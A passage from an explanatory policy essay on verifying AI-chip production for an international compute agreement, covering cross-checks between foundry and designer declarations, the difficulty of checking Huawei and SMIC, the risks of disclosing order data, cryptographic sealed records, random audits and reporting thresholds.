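Foreign memory makers' records could help check at most 510,000 of these units, about a third. They would be less useful for the smuggled memory, since the invoices would not name Huawei as the buyer. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026. After that, nearly all of its legally obtained memory will come from Chinese companies that answer to the same government. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei aims to own memory and packaging as well as processor manufacturing. That would weaken this check further.

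Inspectors at SMIC could count wafers and compare its capacity with the orders declared by all its customers. These customers include Huawei and Cambricon, which compete for SMIC's wafers. Cambricon hopes to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* (Tom's Hardware). If the declared orders used only half of SMIC's advanced capacity while its machines ran all day, inspectors would know that some orders were missing.

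Equipment makers' sales and repair records could help inspectors find undeclared plants. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Huawei had bought more than $9 billion of chipmaking tools. But Huawei has also created a tool company, SiCarrier, whose records would not be independent of Huawei.

Outsiders can sometimes learn who made a chip by examining it. TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone and found that its processor was made with SMIC's process, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025). A teardown like this can expose a false statement about who made a chip, but not one about how many were made.

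Whistleblowers could reveal the true quantities. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, including for checking claims about chip production. A joint lie would involve planners, accountants and shipping staff at both companies, and any of them could expose it. But exposing a lie ordered by their own government would be far riskier than exposing only their employer. An agreement would need to guarantee private interviews and offer witnesses and their families somewhere safe to live.

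Even a small error in the world total could hide a serious violation. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 chips will have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's. If Huawei and SMIC hid a fifth of Huawei's computing power, the missing 176,000 H100-equivalents would be less than 1 percent of Nvidia's output, but 11,000 times the largest group of chips that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

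### A company that makes its own designs

When Samsung or Intel manufactures a chip it designed, the same management is responsible for both declarations. *q* is then effectively 1, and the second declaration is a copy of the first. The agreement might as well require one combined report and more frequent inspections.

This applies to particular chips, not the whole company. For example, Intel had TSMC make its Gaudi 3 accelerator, so TSMC's declaration could have been checked against Intel's. Samsung also makes chips for other designers, and its declarations for those chips could be checked against theirs.

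When one company both designs and builds a chip, the best outside records are those of its suppliers and buyers. A substrate maker knows roughly how many packages its customer can build, and a cloud company knows how many accelerators it received. Memory suppliers' records are useful for checking Intel, which buys high-bandwidth memory, but not Samsung, which makes its own.

Tax and customs records also help a little. If a company has one subsidiary that makes wafers and another in a different country that sells the chips, they have to set a price for the transfer so that each country can tax its share of the profit. But the same company writes both sides of that record. Customs officers create a more independent record when wafers cross a border for packaging.

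### A design-service firm that belongs partly to its foundry

TSMC's stake of about 35 percent in Global Unichip isn't enough to dictate what the firm reports, and the other shareholders could suffer if the firm were caught lying. But Global Unichip could lose its entire business if it refused to cooperate with TSMC, its only foundry.

If Global Unichip would join in a lie 60 percent of the time, a false figure would have a 3 percent chance of passing, assuming as before that *p* is 5 percent. If the client also had to report, and would join in only 10 percent of the time, the chance would fall to 0.3 percent. The office should therefore use Global Unichip's report mainly to link each foundry order to a client, and use the client's count to check TSMC.

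That depends on the client being genuine. For an unknown start-up, which could be a front, the office would do better to rely on a packaging plant that neither TSMC nor Global Unichip owns.

### What honest designers would be giving away

Even an honest designer has good reasons to object to declaring its orders. They reveal when a new product is coming, how many units the designer expects to sell and which suppliers it depends on. If AMD learned that Nvidia had cut its autumn wafer reservation from 10,000 to 4,000, AMD would know months in advance that Nvidia expected weak demand or a delay.

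Sharing such figures could also harm buyers. A few large companies that can see each other's planned output can keep supply short and prices high without discussing it. Competition authorities are therefore wary of rivals sharing the quantities they plan for the future.

A rival state could use the same information for industrial espionage or sabotage, or to choose which component to cut off. A state may believe that the openness needed to prove its compliance will make it less secure. Harack and colleagues call this general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, and they consider it the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

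The simplest way to protect secrets is to send declarations to a confidential office, but companies could not fully trust it to keep them private. Nvidia and AMD had to give the US government details of their planned sales to China when they applied for export licences. In November 2026, the chairman of a congressional committee used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish this information, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The documents covered requests to sell 3.4 million chips and approvals for more than 879,000. They included figures for individual buyers, such as 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

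There was a public interest in the release, and committee members had voted for it. But the release shows that a company's secrets are safe only while nobody with the power to publish them wants to. An international office would need legal protection from its members' parliaments and should collect as little sensitive information as possible.

The figures were also easy to misread. Business Today reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue from H200s and related chips in China was $2.4 billion. If each chip sold for $25,000, that would be about 96,000 chips, far fewer than the number approved.

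Publishing only totals wouldn't hide much when one company dominates. If a foundry's AI customers ordered a total of 30,000 wafers and Nvidia ordered 24,000, Nvidia would know that its rivals had ordered 6,000. If Nvidia had only one rival at that foundry, it would know that rival's exact order. Totals are also too crude for checking declarations. A foundry could overstate one order by 5,000 dies and understate another by the same amount, and its total would still be correct.

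Delaying publication would help protect secrets, because last year's wafer reservations are much less sensitive than next year's. But the office would need the figures promptly to get any early warning.

### How sealed records would work

Companies could commit to their figures now and reveal them only if there was a problem. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, by Philippe, Glaser and Felten, proposes a similar system for North Korea. The United States wants a full list of the country's nuclear sites, but North Korea fears the list would help an attacker. Under the proposal, North Korea would commit to the complete list at the start but reveal one site at a time.

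Their system relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns any record into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the record, or find a different record that gives the same string. For chip orders, it could work like this:

1. The office sends the foundry and the designer a new random number each quarter. They include it in their records, which proves that they didn't prepare the sealed records before receiving it.
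2. Each company adds a secret random number to each order's record and hashes the result. Without the secret number, an outsider could hash every plausible quantity until one matched.
3. Each company hashes its hashes together in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until only one hash is left. For 1,024 orders this takes ten rounds. The company signs the final hash and sends it to the office.
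4. The next quarter's signature also covers the previous commitment, so the company can't quietly rewrite its history.
5. If the office needs to see an order, the company reveals that record, its secret number and ten other hashes. The office recalculates the final hash from these. If it matches, the record is the original, and the other 1,023 orders are still secret.

A record can also be sealed in layers. An inspector might open the outer one to see the number of wafers and leave the buyer's name sealed until they need it.

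These steps don't tell the office which orders to open. The two companies use different secret numbers, so their hashes will differ even if their quantities agree. Philippe and colleagues didn't have this problem because their system has only one declarant. One solution is to add a standard cryptographic tool, the Pedersen commitment:

C = gˣhʳ.

Here *x* is the quantity, *r* is a secret random number, and *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers. The calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime number, which makes it practically impossible to reverse.

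Suppose a foundry's commitment hides a count of 422,500 dies shipped, and the designer's hides a count of 455,000 received. When the office divides the designer's commitment by the foundry's, the exponents subtract, which leaves a commitment to the difference, 32,500. The companies then exchange their secret numbers for this order and give the office only two differences, one between the quantities and one between the secret numbers. The office can check that 32,500 is correct without learning the size of the order. Both companies have to send their commitments before they exchange anything, because otherwise the designer could copy the foundry's figure.

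The office could also multiply all of a designer's commitments together to get a commitment to its annual total, and ask the designer to reveal only the total. The designer would also have to prove that no quantity was negative, or it could lower its total with a fake order for minus 50,000 chips.

### What a seal cannot prove

A seal proves that a company hasn't changed its record, but not that the record was true. If the foundry and the designer both commit to 422,500 dies when the real number is 455,000, the difference between their figures is zero and the office has no reason to open the records. Sealed records therefore don't reduce *q*, and they would do little to make Huawei's and SMIC's declarations more believable.

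Opening some records at random would help detect joint misreporting. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes how a state could use sealed declarations to show that some of its missile silos are empty. A public random number generator would choose which silos to check by satellite. If two companies falsified 20 of 400 chip orders and the office opened 40 at random, it would have about an 88 percent chance of opening at least one false record. But to tell that a record was false, inspectors would still need to compare it with something physical, such as the wafers or the rejected dies.

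A seal also doesn't prove that the list is complete. In the North Korean case, Philippe and colleagues would divide the map into 151,200 points, each with its own sealed entry, including points with nothing there. If the United States suspected a site, it could name the point, and North Korea would have to show whether it had declared anything there. If it hadn't, inspectors would visit.

Orders don't show where the factories are, but wafers have lot numbers, so an inspector who found an unfamiliar lot in a factory could ask the foundry to prove that the lot was in the sealed records. This would work only if the inspector could get into the factory, and it would miss a secret factory that nobody suspected.

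Both sides also have to trust the hash function. Researchers have broken SHA-1, an older one, by producing two different documents with the same hash. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions so that the seal is secure if at least one of them is. The United States and China could each choose one.

### Who would have to report, and who could be spared

The number of reporting designers would probably be manageable. Epoch AI's sales data cover six large designers, and the first US approved list, which excludes Chinese designers, includes 33. A reasonable guess is 20 to 50 companies worldwide.

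If 40 chip designers each spent 40 hours on every quarterly declaration, the total would be 6,400 hours a year, about the work of three or four full-time employees. Each company's share would be 160 hours, or about a month of one person's time. That would be negligible for Nvidia but more significant for a start-up with 20 staff, and the software for sealed records would cost extra.

The draft treaty's limit outside monitored sites is 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. That would be far too low as a reporting threshold for designers, because one wafer can hold more computing power than that. Almost every company that made an AI chip would have to report.

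A threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents a year would exempt most companies that are only making prototypes. That many chips would be worth about $31 million at the 2025 price and take roughly one carrier of 25 wafers to make. They would still be enough to be dangerous, because the draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and 1,000 H100s could reach that limit in about 29 days, while 16 would need five years. These times assume that each chip runs at 40 percent of its peak speed, which is about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

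The exemption would therefore have to be narrow. A small designer could skip its own declaration, but the foundry would still report every wafer and buyers would still register the chips, so the office would lose only its second count of small orders.

A large designer might split its orders to stay below the threshold. Ten shell companies that each ordered 900 H100-equivalents would get 9,000 in total without any of them having to report. A designer could also order 900 in December and 900 in January if the threshold applied to calendar years.

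To prevent this, the office could add up orders for the same design, and orders from companies with the same owner, across all foundries and over any 12-month period. The shell companies could disguise a shared design by changing the layout slightly, but each new layout would need its own expensive mask set. An honest foundry would notice if ten supposedly unrelated customers wanted the same masks.

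The office could also require a full declaration from one in 20 exempt companies, chosen at random each year. If ten of them were shell companies, the office would have about a 40 percent chance of choosing at least one in the first year. Most genuine start-ups would never have to file a full declaration, and those that did would need to explain only a few wafers.
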